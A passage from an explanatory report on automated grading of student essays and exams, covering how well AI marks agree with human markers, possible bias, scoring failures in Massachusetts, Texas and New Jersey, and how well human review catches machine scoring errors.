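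Claude did worst on drawings. One question asked students to draw the shapes that three graphics commands would produce. QWK on this question was 0.74, as good as on the written answers. But when Claude marked 15 other drawings twice, a week apart, it gave the same mark to only five. The intraclass correlation (1 is perfect consistency) was 0.52, though with so few drawings the true figure could be almost anywhere from 0.01 to 0.80. Claude seems to have given one faulty drawing full marks because of a note the student had written beside it.

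Agreement was even lower on two questions about screen refresh rates, with QWKs of 0.26 and 0.15. Claude tended to give marks for correct definitions that didn't address the misleading advice in the question. On other questions, it gave marks for words such as "smooth" and "rough" when the student hadn't explained what those words meant for the image.

### Accurate comments and inaccurate scores

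AlGhamdi's results show that it is risky to judge a score by the comment that comes with it. On the refresh-rate question, where QWK was 0.15, AlGhamdi judged Claude's comments accurate for all 12 students who had lost marks. On the drawings, where QWK was 0.74, only three of the 11 comments on lost marks were accurate. Across the whole exam, 93% of the comments on lost marks were accurate, but a school can't use that figure to work out an error rate for the scores.

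In the psychology project, the models' comments were three to eight times longer than the original markers'. The University of Cambridge reports that when the researchers limited the length, staff and students in focus groups found it hard to tell the models' comments from human ones. The models also often put work in the wrong degree class, and a student who receives a fluent, sensible comment has little reason to doubt the mark that comes with it.

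### Differences between groups of students

A system can have a small average error and still mark one group of students too low. The models' response to writing style could cause such a bias. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling errors and length. Five of these features correlated reliably with the examiners' marks, while 20 did so with the machine marks averaged across models. When the researchers reduced the features to six components and added the university the work came from, these factors accounted for 39% of the variation in the machine marks and 11% in the human marks. Averaging slightly exaggerates the contrast, but the figure for each model alone was still between 32% and 37%.

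Longer and more information-dense work tended to get higher marks from both the examiners and the models. Sentence complexity predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relation to the examiners' marks, so a model could undermark a student who makes a good argument in short, plain sentences. Corsi and colleagues point out that such features vary with language background and education, so rewarding them could shift marks between groups for reasons unrelated to attainment. They did not compare the marks of different groups, so their findings give a reason to look for bias but do not measure it.

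Corsi and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 and 2025 that looked at scores more directly. In these studies, language models' scores varied with the writer's gender, race or first language. A model can sometimes infer these traits from the text, and the bias was strongest when the inference was right. If these findings hold, removing names from essays would not be enough to prevent the bias. But Corsi and colleagues don't give the size of the differences, and both studies are older than the models that Corsi and colleagues tested.

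The clearest recent experiment concerns comments. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing*, reports a study in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen of Stanford University had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B comment on 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They randomly attached descriptions of the writer's race, gender, achievement, disability or fluency in English, and in another round used only names associated with a race or gender. Because the essays stayed the same, any systematic change in the comments must have come from the description or name.

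The comments did change with the description of the student. Those for students described as female used more emotional words, such as "love", while those for students described as male were more often direct criticism. "Unmotivated" students got more praise and more corrections of spelling and grammar, and "motivated" ones got more advice on argument and structure. These differences could affect what students learn, especially if software passes on background details from school records.

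The experiment doesn't show whether the scores would change too. A model might praise one student and criticise another while giving both a 14. Researchers could test this by using the same design and comparing marks instead of comments. Until someone does so with current models, it would be premature to say either that these models mark a particular group up or down by a given amount or that they treat all groups alike.

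Close agreement between machine and human marks doesn't necessarily show that either set is fair. Olivos and colleagues cite research showing racial and gender bias among teachers. If a model and a teacher both mark the same group too low, their marks can still agree closely.

### What agreement can show about validity

A mark is valid to the extent that it measures what the assessment is supposed to measure. Agreement with human marks is indirect evidence of validity, and it is only as good as those marks. Suppose several trained markers independently mark a large sample of a school's own essays, and the software matches each of them about as well as they match one another, including on the best and worst work. Replacing one of those markers with the software should then not change many more grades than replacing them with another person would. None of these studies shows this level of agreement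 for essays, though it would be useful to establish before releasing any grades automatically.

But even close agreement wouldn't show that the software and the markers had the same reasons for their scores. In many classes, the students who argue well also write complex sentences. A system that responded only to sentence complexity could therefore agree closely with the markers, but it would mark down a student who argues well in plain English. It would also become less accurate for everybody once students learned which kind of sentence earned marks. The OpRaise report, from the same project as the psychology study, found that the best system agreed with examiners at some of the universities about as well as examiners agree with one another, but still concluded that the evidence "challenged the validity of AI marking".

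To find out which features of an essay affect its automated score, researchers have to change one at a time. They could remove a key step from the argument without changing the style, and then rewrite the original essay in simpler sentences without changing the argument. If the rubric is about argument, the first change should lower the mark and the second should hardly affect it.

Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show who is wrong. When AlGhamdi went back over the disputed items in the graphics exam, Claude's mark seemed right in eight cases, and AlGhamdi raised the human mark to match. In seven others AlGhamdi overruled Claude. All fifteen would have lowered Claude's score on an agreement statistic. Agreement with human markers therefore can't show that a system is better than they are, since every human mistake it corrects lowers its agreement. Someone has to reread the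 disputed answers, preferably without knowing which mark came from the software. AlGhamdi knew by that stage, which may have influenced some decisions.

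## What has happened when scores were released without a person reading the work?

The accuracy studies compared every machine score with an examiner's mark. In live use most essays have no second mark, so a wrong score stands until somebody notices it. The fullest accounts of this come from US state school tests. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Texas all use software trained on answers that people had scored, so it may fail differently from a general chatbot.

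### The misscored essays in Massachusetts

Students in Massachusetts take the MCAS, the state's standardised tests, in grades 3 to 8 and again in high school. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs the tests with a contractor, Cognia. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, every grade 10 essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and trained people read 10% of the responses as a check, so the computer alone scores most of the younger students' essays.

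The state had tested automated scoring carefully. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) describes a trial in which an engine rescored nearly 400,000 responses from the 2018 tests after the real results had gone out. The engine met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures. Such a trial can show how well an engine scores essays, but not whether a live system will run without a fault several years later.

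In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' essays didn't match their scores, and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com gave the district's account in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent, thought one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. She re-rated a third essay, which had received 0 out of 7, as a 6. That was her own rating, not an official rescore, but six points are at least an eighth of all the points on the English test at that age.

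After DESE learned of the problem, Cognia investigated and had the affected essays rescored. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, fewer than one in 500, had been misscored across 145 districts. DESE blamed a temporary technical issue, which it said was resolved in early August. It also said the issue affected an average of one or two students in each of those districts, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals. Those totals average nearly ten essays per district, or about five students even if each had two essays misscored.

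The software produced the scores, DESE released them to schools, a teacher found the error, and the contractor corrected it before the full release, when families had not yet seen the results. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) put official results and student reports in late September, and until then school staff could not share the early data outside their own organisation.

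DESE presented this as evidence that its safeguards worked, because it gives districts preliminary results so that they can report problems. That is partly fair, but the published window for reporting discrepancies was 6 to 11 August, several weeks after the teacher reported the problem. The procedure also seems to have been designed for a different kind of mistake. Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026) describes an online tool that handles wrong student numbers, accommodations, absences and duplicate records, but it doesn't list essay scores.

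The teacher could find the error only because the school had the essays as well as the scores. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a set of slides for schools, the early release included only about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8. If the third essay had been in the other half, the teacher would have seen a zero without the essay to check it against. The same slides list essays under "hand-scored items", so a teacher who relied on the slides would have assumed that a person had read the essay and given it a zero.

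DESE evidently hadn't learned of the faulty scores from the 10% human check by then, although a random tenth of the essays would probably have included some of them. Crocker-Roberge supports automated scoring because schools get results sooner, but she told Boston.com that one human reading for every ten essays may not be enough for high-stakes reporting.

A similar fault could now reach families before anyone corrects it. In 2026 the state opened an online portal where parents can see preliminary results before the final ones arrive in September. The preliminary results "could change slightly", according to a letter from the commissioner (Massachusetts DESE, 2026). More people can now notice an odd score, but some will make decisions based on it. MCAS results no longer count towards graduation, though they can qualify a high school student for a scholarship.

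### New Jersey's move away from two markers

New Jersey's use of scoring software grew gradually. Jeffrey Hauger, who ran the state's assessments from 2010 to 2018, recalls that around 2016 a person and a machine scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. A department spokesperson confirmed in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that by 2025, software alone scored about 90% of student essays on the state tests and the high school exit exam.

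For 2026 the state introduced new tests from Cambium Assessment, which also works on the Texas tests. People first scored students' writing from practice tests held in October and November, and Cambium trained its scoring engine on those scores. The state says the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT. If the engine flags a response as "unusual" or "borderline", a person scores it. In its proposal, Cambium assumed that 25% of responses would go to trained scorers at another company, Measurement Incorporated.

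That 25% was a planning figure, and the actual share may have been quite different. Schiff and Boczany (2026), in *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting*, told the state board that "extensive hand scoring" of the writing and the need to set pass marks for a new test had delayed the results, but gave no percentage. They expect the spring 2027 results almost two months earlier than in previous years, which suggests that the state doesn't plan to repeat the hand scoring on the same scale.

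None of this shows that New Jersey's scores were wrong, and the state's teachers' union objected mainly to the risk of errors. Its president, Steve Beatty, wanted a person to check the writing of any student who failed. He worried that a student might fail "only to find out later on that there was some sort of error", though a student might also never find out.

### Disputed scores in Texas

Texas began automatically scoring written answers on its STAAR tests in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year on human scorers.

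The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the scoring of that spring's reading and writing tests. Cambium's engine scored all 9.69 million responses, and about 72% got no other score. People scored the rest without seeing the engine's scores, and the human scores became final. The system sent them a random 10%, some responses with unusual features, and those in the lowest tenth for engine confidence.

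This confidence measure seems to have been more useful than the language models' ratings of their own confidence were in the psychology study, since the engine agreed less with people on the responses it marked as doubtful. Another rule automatically gave a zero to essays of fewer than nine words, and nobody checked them. A person chose that rule in advance, and it is probably right for nearly every such essay.

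The agency concluded that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. The Dallas school district was less sure. In 2024 it asked the state to have people rescore 4,600 tests, and about 44% came back with higher scores, a district official told Government Technology. The next year it sent in thousands more, and nearly 40% went up. Among the third-grade tests that it challenged, 85% did. (Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* gives a lower overall figure of about one-third.)

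Dallas chose which tests to challenge and had to pay $50 for each one that didn't improve, so it had good reason to pick scores that looked too low. At $50 each, the unsuccessful challenges in 2024 would have cost nearly $130,000. Some scores would also have risen if a person had done the original scoring and another person had rescored the work. For both reasons, the 44% figure is not the engine's error rate. To find out how much of the change was due to the software, the state would need to rescore a similar batch of human-scored essays.

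The state's own scorers later raised scores on around 2,000 tests from 2024. Those students benefited because a large district had staff to review the results and money to risk on the fee. A small district with the same doubts might well let the scores stand.

Texas AFT, a teachers' union, raised a different concern. Roughly eight in ten written responses on an autumn English exam got zero after the switch, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when only people scored them. The state replied that lower scores are expected in autumn because many students who sit that exam are retaking it after falling short. Both explanations fit the totals, and comparing two different groups of students cannot show which is right. Having people score a random batch of the autumn responses would help to settle the matter.

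### Extra checks near the pass mark

Texas and New Jersey now recheck the scores of some students who narrowly miss a threshold. In December 2025, the Texas Education Agency introduced automatic rescoring of essays for students whose raw score is within one point of the next performance level. The rescoring is automatic in the sense that students don't have to request it, and a person may or may not do it.

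New Jersey does have a person review some students' writing, but its rule is narrower. The pass mark on its graduation test is 450. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that an additional human scorer reviews a student's writing if the student is within two points of the pass mark, such as at 448 or 449, and received the lowest possible score on both parts of the writing rubric. A student at 449 whose writing scored slightly above the minimum gets no additional review. New Zealand's qualifications authority has also had people check scripts near the pass mark on a machine-scored writing test.

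Checking scores near the pass mark is a sensible use of limited time, because small errors matter most there. It is much worse at catching large errors, which can move a student's total outside the range that gets checked. For example, a student whose true total is two points above a threshold might get 0 on an essay that deserved 6, as the Lowell essay apparently did. The total would fall to four points below the threshold, outside a one-point margin, and nobody would reread the essay. If the engine had taken off only three points, the student would have been one point short and would have qualified for the check.

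Texas also made a large correction in 2026 that did not involve its scoring engine. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students received extra credit for typed answers of a word, number or phrase. Content experts had reviewed answers that didn't fit the original scoring rules. For example, they might accept "ferst" when the right answer was "first".

Like correcting a multiple-choice key, one such decision can fix every affected score, including those of students who never complained. Cognia could do something similar in Massachusetts because the errors came from one technical fault. But if an engine has merely given an unusual essay the wrong score, finding that mistake doesn't identify any others.

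### What a low number of challenges shows

A university can let students challenge scores directly. In a 2025 study of four US political science courses, GPT-4 graded about 88% of 3,080 short answers by 271 students, who could ask for a person to regrade their work. This arrangement may be reasonable for low-stakes work, and it gives students an option that the Massachusetts children didn't have. However, a low number of regrade requests could be mistaken for evidence that few grades were wrong.

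The rate of regrade requests can be much lower than the error rate. Suppose the software scores 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong, half too high and half too low. The 50 students whose scores are too high are unlikely to complain. If one in five of the 50 whose scores are too low asks for a regrade, the instructor receives ten requests, all justified. That is a challenge rate of 1% when 10% of the scores are wrong.

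One in five may be optimistic. A student who misunderstood the material will struggle to see that an answer deserved more credit. Asking for a regrade takes time, which may not seem worthwhile for a single mark on a short answer. Some students will worry about annoying the instructor or losing marks in the regrade. Confident students probably ask more often, so regrading on request can correct errors unevenly even when everyone has the same right to it.

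The number of successful challenges is a poor guide too, as the Dallas figures show. If all ten students in the example get their marks back, a critic could say the software was wrong in 100% of the cases anyone checked. The instructor would learn more by regrading 100 randomly chosen answers, including unchallenged ones, without first seeing the software's scores.

### How the errors surfaced

England's A-level results of 2020 are the best-known public failure of automated grading, although no software marked any work against a rubric. The exams that decide most university places were cancelled because of the pandemic, so Ofqual used a statistical model that combined teachers' rankings of their students with each school's past results. The grades came out on 13 August, and nearly 40% were lower than the teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual let students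 keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher, but universities had already turned some students down. People had decided to use the model, chosen its rules and issued its results, yet they still disagreed about who was responsible after the grades were withdrawn. The prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm", while Ofqual's chair told MPs that the education secretary had decided to cancel exams and use calculated grades. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned.

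Students could see at once that something was wrong in that case because so many of them had a teacher's judgement to compare with the result. When a machine scores an essay, students usually have less information for judging whether the score is right.

| Case | How the problem surfaced | Could students have found it themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts essays, 2025 | A teacher compared essays with their scores | No, because families did not yet have the results |
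| Dallas essays, 2024 and 2025 | The district paid to challenge scores it doubted | Only by judging their own essays against the rubric |
| Texas typed answers, 2026 | State experts reviewed answers outside the original rules | Perhaps, if they could see which answers the state accepted |
| England's A-levels, 2020 | Students and schools compared grades with teachers' assessments | They could see a surprising grade, but had no marked exam to check |

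In the two essay cases, the school or district raised the problem, not a student. Swanson's students did catch his tool's mistakes, but mostly when it had missed work they knew was there. A ten-year-old would find it much harder to argue that an essay's ideas were developed well enough to earn more than a 3.

Large errors are also easier to notice. Anyone who reads a good essay can see that a zero is wrong, but a 4 that should have been a 5 looks like ordinary marking. The Lowell teacher also found errors of one and two points in the other two essays, but it's hard to say whether these would have prompted an investigation without the zero. Scores that are too generous hardly appear in these accounts, probably because the people who receive them have no reason to object.

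## Does human checking catch the scoring errors?

An obvious remedy for errors like those in Massachusetts is to have people check the scores before release. A check can miss a wrong score because nobody looks at it or because a reviewer accepts it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong scores.

### Teachers and deliberately wrong scores

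In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong score they are shown. Each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise from their own field, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise labelled each of its five answers as correct or incorrect.

Each teacher saw an exercise with a mark of 5. For about half of them, the exercise had four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, it had one correct answer and a fair mark of 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

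| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh scores was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure is based on a difference of 0.30 marks on a ten-mark exercise, adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 marks, or about 14%.

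The size of the gaps under both labels is arguably more worrying. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark. Even with a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them, teachers gave marks that were, on average, still about half that distance from the fair mark when the 5 was too harsh, and over 60% of it when the 5 was too generous.

The suggested 5 may not explain all of this, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers might have given the weak exercise more than 2 even without one. Several said in their closing survey comments that illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances should affect a grade, so they may not have shared the researchers' idea of a fair mark.

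Goulas and colleagues also conclude that teachers corrected generous errors equally well under both labels, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish that. Its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, although they report a significant difference between the two cases when they analyse them together.

They explain the harsh case by suggesting that strictness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect, and views of its responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. This explanation is harder to accept than the effect itself, because it requires the AI label to have raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, yet the same paper reports that teachers rated the colleague as more able in both cases. The teachers also gave these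 ratings after choosing a mark, so some who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated the grader highly to justify their decision.

The effect looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from Megalokonomou's university, presents these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper is more cautious because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. The contrast between harsh and generous scores also calls for caution. Goulas and Megalokonomou's (2024) registered plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, was for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and its public part doesn't mention the direction of the error. The larger final sample is a strength, but the contrast needs replicating.

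A survey experiment also cannot show how many errors teachers miss at school. The median participant spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and marked one exercise with a suggested score, and no real student's grade depended on the result. A teacher marking 200 history essays has no answer key and may be tired by the fortieth. These conditions could make her rely more on the suggested score or, as Goulas and colleagues acknowledge, judge more independently. In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), an article for the news site PsyPost, Megalokonomou adds that real teachers use a tool repeatedly. They might learn where it goes wrong or stop checking after fifty correct scores in a row.

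Two later trials could fill some of these gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to have 1,500 teachers grade short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a brief reason. Some of the suggestions would be wrong, so the results could show whether teachers can tell good advice from bad. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script. A third would mark it without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. In spring 2026 the trial registry listed no results for either study, and no results seem to have appeared since.

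### What an approval rate measures

Companies that sell grading tools can track how often teachers accept suggested grades in ordinary use, data that these experiments can't provide. Agilix Labs' press release *Teacher acceptance of AI-suggested grades has grown from 48% to 63%* (2026) covers BusyBee, a tool that holds each suggested score and comment until a teacher approves it. Teachers now approve 63% of the suggested grades without edits, up from 48% at launch a year earlier. The figures come from 3 million pieces of school work, and Agilix presents the rise as a sign of growing trust.

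Teachers may approve more of the tool's suggestions because the suggestions have improved or because they are checking less carefully, and "trust" describes both. Suppose that at launch 48 of every 100 suggestions were good enough to release, and teachers approved exactly those. If the tool improved until 63 were good enough and teachers stayed just as careful, the approval rate would rise to 63% and every approved grade would be sound. The rate would also rise to 63% if the tool didn't improve and teachers began to approve 15 of the 52 bad suggestions, but then 15 in every 100 pieces of work would get a bad grade that a teacher had approved.

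Other changes could have raised the rate too. Teachers who disliked the tool may have stopped using it, and those who stayed may have started writing rubrics that suit it. Some edits may have changed only the comment. The release includes no figures for the accuracy of the scores or for the errors that teachers caught. Agilix could settle much of this by having teachers mark, without seeing the suggested scores, random samples of approved work from launch and from the latest month.

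Agreement was even higher in a university trial. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a large undergraduate course in which teaching assistants wrote feedback with or without AI suggestions. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, the assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's judgements and edited the other 12%. This trial also provided separate evidence that the suggestions were useful. Students who received the AI-assisted comments revised their work better, by about as much as a move from the 50th percentile to the 70th. The assistants also said the AI pointed out student mistakes they had missed.

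So the checking can work in both directions. Still, one assistant admitted, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." The trial was about comments, so we can't tell from it how many wrong grades the assistants would have caught.

### Sending only the doubtful answers to people

Selective review, in which people mark only the doubtful answers, requires a way to identify them. The language models' confidence ratings did not help in the psychology study, so researchers have looked for other signals.

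*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) reports a trial of one at ETH Zürich, a technical university in Switzerland. Teaching assistants had already marked the exam's open-ended problems, using four to six rubric items for each. GPT-5 marked the same handwritten pages with the same rubric, and the researchers compared the results for 342 students.

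Their filter asks how surprising each AI score is. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each item's difficulty from the whole set of scores. The expected score of a student on an item is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. The risk of accepting the AI's score is the distance between that score and *p*, the student's expected score. Suppose a strong student has an expected score of 0.9 on an item worth one point. If GPT-5 awards the point, the risk is 0.1 and the score stands, but if it awards nothing, the risk is 0.9 and a person marks the item.

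The filter can catch scoring errors. One strong student made a sign error at the start of a problem and then worked correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later work, but GPT-5 generally could not give such credit and awarded one point instead of two. The filter rated GPT-5's decisions on that problem as high risk.

The researchers could also add a rule that sends people every item for which the AI gave no credit. The table shows three of the settings. R² is the square of the correlation between the AI's marks and the assistants' marks, so its maximum is 1.

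| Filter | Items accepted without a person | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 |
| Accept if the risk is 0.3 or less | 81% | 0.89 |
| Accept if the risk is 0.2 or less and the AI gave some credit | About 30% | 0.95 |

Kortemeyer and colleagues consider the agreement without filtering good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for a high-stakes exam. The strictest filter setting brings agreement much closer to what such an exam requires, but people then have to mark about 70% of the items.

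That may be less work than it sounds. GPT-5 awarded fewer than half of the available points on average, so the rule about items with no credit probably accounts for most of the 70%. Many students had skipped some or all of these problems because the multiple-choice section carried most of the marks. A person can confirm a blank page in seconds, but some students had written their answers on the wrong page or on loose sheets, where the AI didn't look.

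The looser setting saves more work but is less likely to catch wrong scores given to weak students. Suppose a weak student has an expected score of 0.2 on an item, answers it correctly, and gets no credit from GPT-5. The risk is only 0.2, so the wrong score stands, whereas the same error on the strong student's script would go to a person. The filter also estimates ability from the AI's own scores, so a student whose handwriting the AI misreads throughout the exam will look weak. Sending every item that gets no credit to a person prevents this, which is a good reason to accept the extra work.

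*Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024), an earlier study at ETH, describes a similar option, in which only teaching assistants may mark an item as incorrect.

Sending only the zeros to people suits a system that tends to be too strict. AlGhamdi cites a 2024 study of a thermodynamics exam in which about 95% of the students the AI passed had also passed under human marking, but the AI passed only about half of those who should have passed. Newer models may be too generous. GPT-5 gave the calculus students 7.89 points on average, compared with the assistants' 7.35, and Claude was too generous on AlGhamdi's graphics exam. If people review only the zeros, an undeserved point can be released without anyone checking it.

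Kortemeyer and colleagues applied their filter to an exam that people had already marked, and assumed all the marks were right. They therefore measured which items the filter would send to people, not how well people would then mark them. In live use, a reviewer might see that the AI had given an answer zero, the kind of harsh score that the Greek teachers were slow to correct. Hiding the score would avoid this and add little work, since the reviewer has to read the answer anyway.

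Other filters have had mixed results. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a system that scores each answer ten times and accepts the result only if enough of the runs agree, so a mistake repeated in all ten runs is still accepted. On a five-way grading scale, a stricter threshold cut the share of accepted answers from 92.8% to 54%, but accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 64.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, the strict setting would accept 540 scores, and about 194 of them would be wrong.

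*CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) reports a much clearer separation, using a confidence measure calibrated to reflect how often the scores are right. On one set of short answers, the system accepted 35% of its scores. Quadratic weighted kappa with the human marks was 0.88 for the accepted scores and 0.54 for the rest, and the average error of the accepted scores was about a third as large. Even so, roughly one in nine accepted scores was off by more than one mark.

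### Checking a random sample

A random sample can show how often the system is wrong, as long as errors are fairly common. Suppose 20 of the 200 history essays have scores that are more than one mark out. If the teacher reads 20 essays at random, she has an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the bad scores. But on average she will find only two of them, and the other 18 will stay wrong unless she reads more essays.

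Rare errors need far larger samples. In Massachusetts, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, or one in 536. The chance that a randomly chosen essay has a sound score is therefore about 0.99813. The chance that every essay in a sample of n has a sound score is:

(1 − 1,400 ÷ 750,000)ⁿ

Someone who read 300 of the essays would have about a 57% chance of finding no errors. They would need to read about 1,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

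Even if reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300 essays, an error rate of nearly 1% is still plausible, which would mean about 7,500 wrong scores in 750,000.

These calculations assume that the reader recognises every wrong score. A reader who recognises only half of them would have to read about 3,200 essays for the same 95% chance. A sample of 1,600 would contain only three of the 1,400 errors on average, so the state would still have to find the others.

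A random tenth of the essays in Massachusetts would have included about 140 of the faulty scores, so sample size alone can't explain why the 10% human check didn't reveal the problem first. Human and machine scores often differ by a point for ordinary reasons, so the faulty ones could easily look like normal disagreement among 75,000 scores unless somebody reread the essays with the largest differences.

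### Looking where errors are likely

Errors from a single fault often cluster. If all 1,400 wrong scores had been in one batch of 14,000 essays, one in ten of those essays would have had a wrong score. Checking 30 of them at random would have given a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong score.

Checkers can read fewer essays only if they know which batch to suspect. Otherwise, they would have to read 30 essays from each of about 54 batches, or roughly 1,600 in all, which is no better than the simple random sample. If the software's logs show that the scoring service restarted on Tuesday afternoon, reading 30 essays from that afternoon is more useful than reading several hundred from the whole year. The state described the Massachusetts fault as temporary, which suggests that the errors were close together in time. But they were spread over 145 districts, so checking one district thoroughly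 would have been a poor way to find them.

Some clusters are predictable from the type of question. In the calculus exam, a sketching task produced more surprising scores than the determinant or the differential equation. On AlGhamdi's exam, Claude had trouble with drawings and with working out which option a student had finally chosen after correcting a multiple-choice answer. An instructor with limited time would probably catch more errors by checking these answers than by checking a random selection.

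Scoring errors can also cluster by student. In the calculus exam, some students had several high-risk scores because their handwriting was illegible, and others probably because they wrote answers on the wrong page. A reviewer who checks single answers at random might find one of these errors and take it for an isolated slip, while looking through the student's whole script would reveal the rest.

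Targeted checks, however, are designed to find expected faults, so a school still needs some random checks to discover others.

### Ways to improve the review

Several designs might make reviewers better at noticing wrong scores. The evidence for them on grading is thin.

| Design | Has it been tried on grading? |
|---|---|
| The reviewer scores the work before seeing the AI score | Assistants in the Michigan feedback trial reported working this way, but the trial did not test it separately |
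| Only a person may mark an answer wrong | Yes, on exams that people had already marked |
| The AI score comes with a reason | A registered trial includes this, but has no published results |
| Reviewers get a warning that the AI makes mistakes | The evidence below comes from a different task |
| Reviewers get training in spotting AI errors | Megalokonomou's team is developing a course |
| The school plants known errors among the scores | The Greek experiment did this once, not as a routine check |

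Reviewers who score an answer before seeing the AI's score avoid anchoring on it, as do people who mark separately from the system. Reviewers should record their score before the AI's appears, because people may overestimate how independent their judgment was. Checking a whole class this way takes as long as marking without AI, but a school could use the method for doubtful answers and a random sample.

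Research on radiologists gives some indirect support. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so reviewers can go wrong by relying on AI too little as well as too much. An earlier version of the paper concluded that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI assistance. The study did not cover grading, so it is only a reason to test the idea there.

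*AI augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* reports that AI support made the marking of teachers' portfolios faster and more consistent. But greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy, because two markers who both move towards the same AI suggestion will agree more often even if the suggestion is wrong.

A warning is easy to give and may help slightly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a classification task with a biased AI, in which 93% of the people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes mistakes is easier than correcting a particular mistake, and Megalokonomou doubts that telling teachers about AI errors is enough. She wants training to show them when their own judgement is likely to fail.

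A school could test whether human checking works by putting 20 deliberately wrong scores into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Some planted scores should be too high and others too low, and they should include small errors, such as a 12 that ought to be 14, as well as obvious ones, such as an absurd zero. Reviewers should know that the school does this, and the school has to remove every planted score before releasing the grades. It could then compare catch rates before and after a training course, or between the first and last twenty essays of an evening.

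## What are the arguments for and against automatic release?

If reviewers miss many wrong scores, a school may ask why students should wait for the review. People who defend AI scoring usually add that a person should check the scores, so their arguments don't necessarily support releasing grades unchecked. A case for automatic release also has to show that the check does students more harm than good.

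Williamson worries about the energy and water that AI uses and about the security of students' work. These concerns are just as serious when a teacher also reads every essay, so they are not objections to automatic release in particular.

### Faster results and more practice

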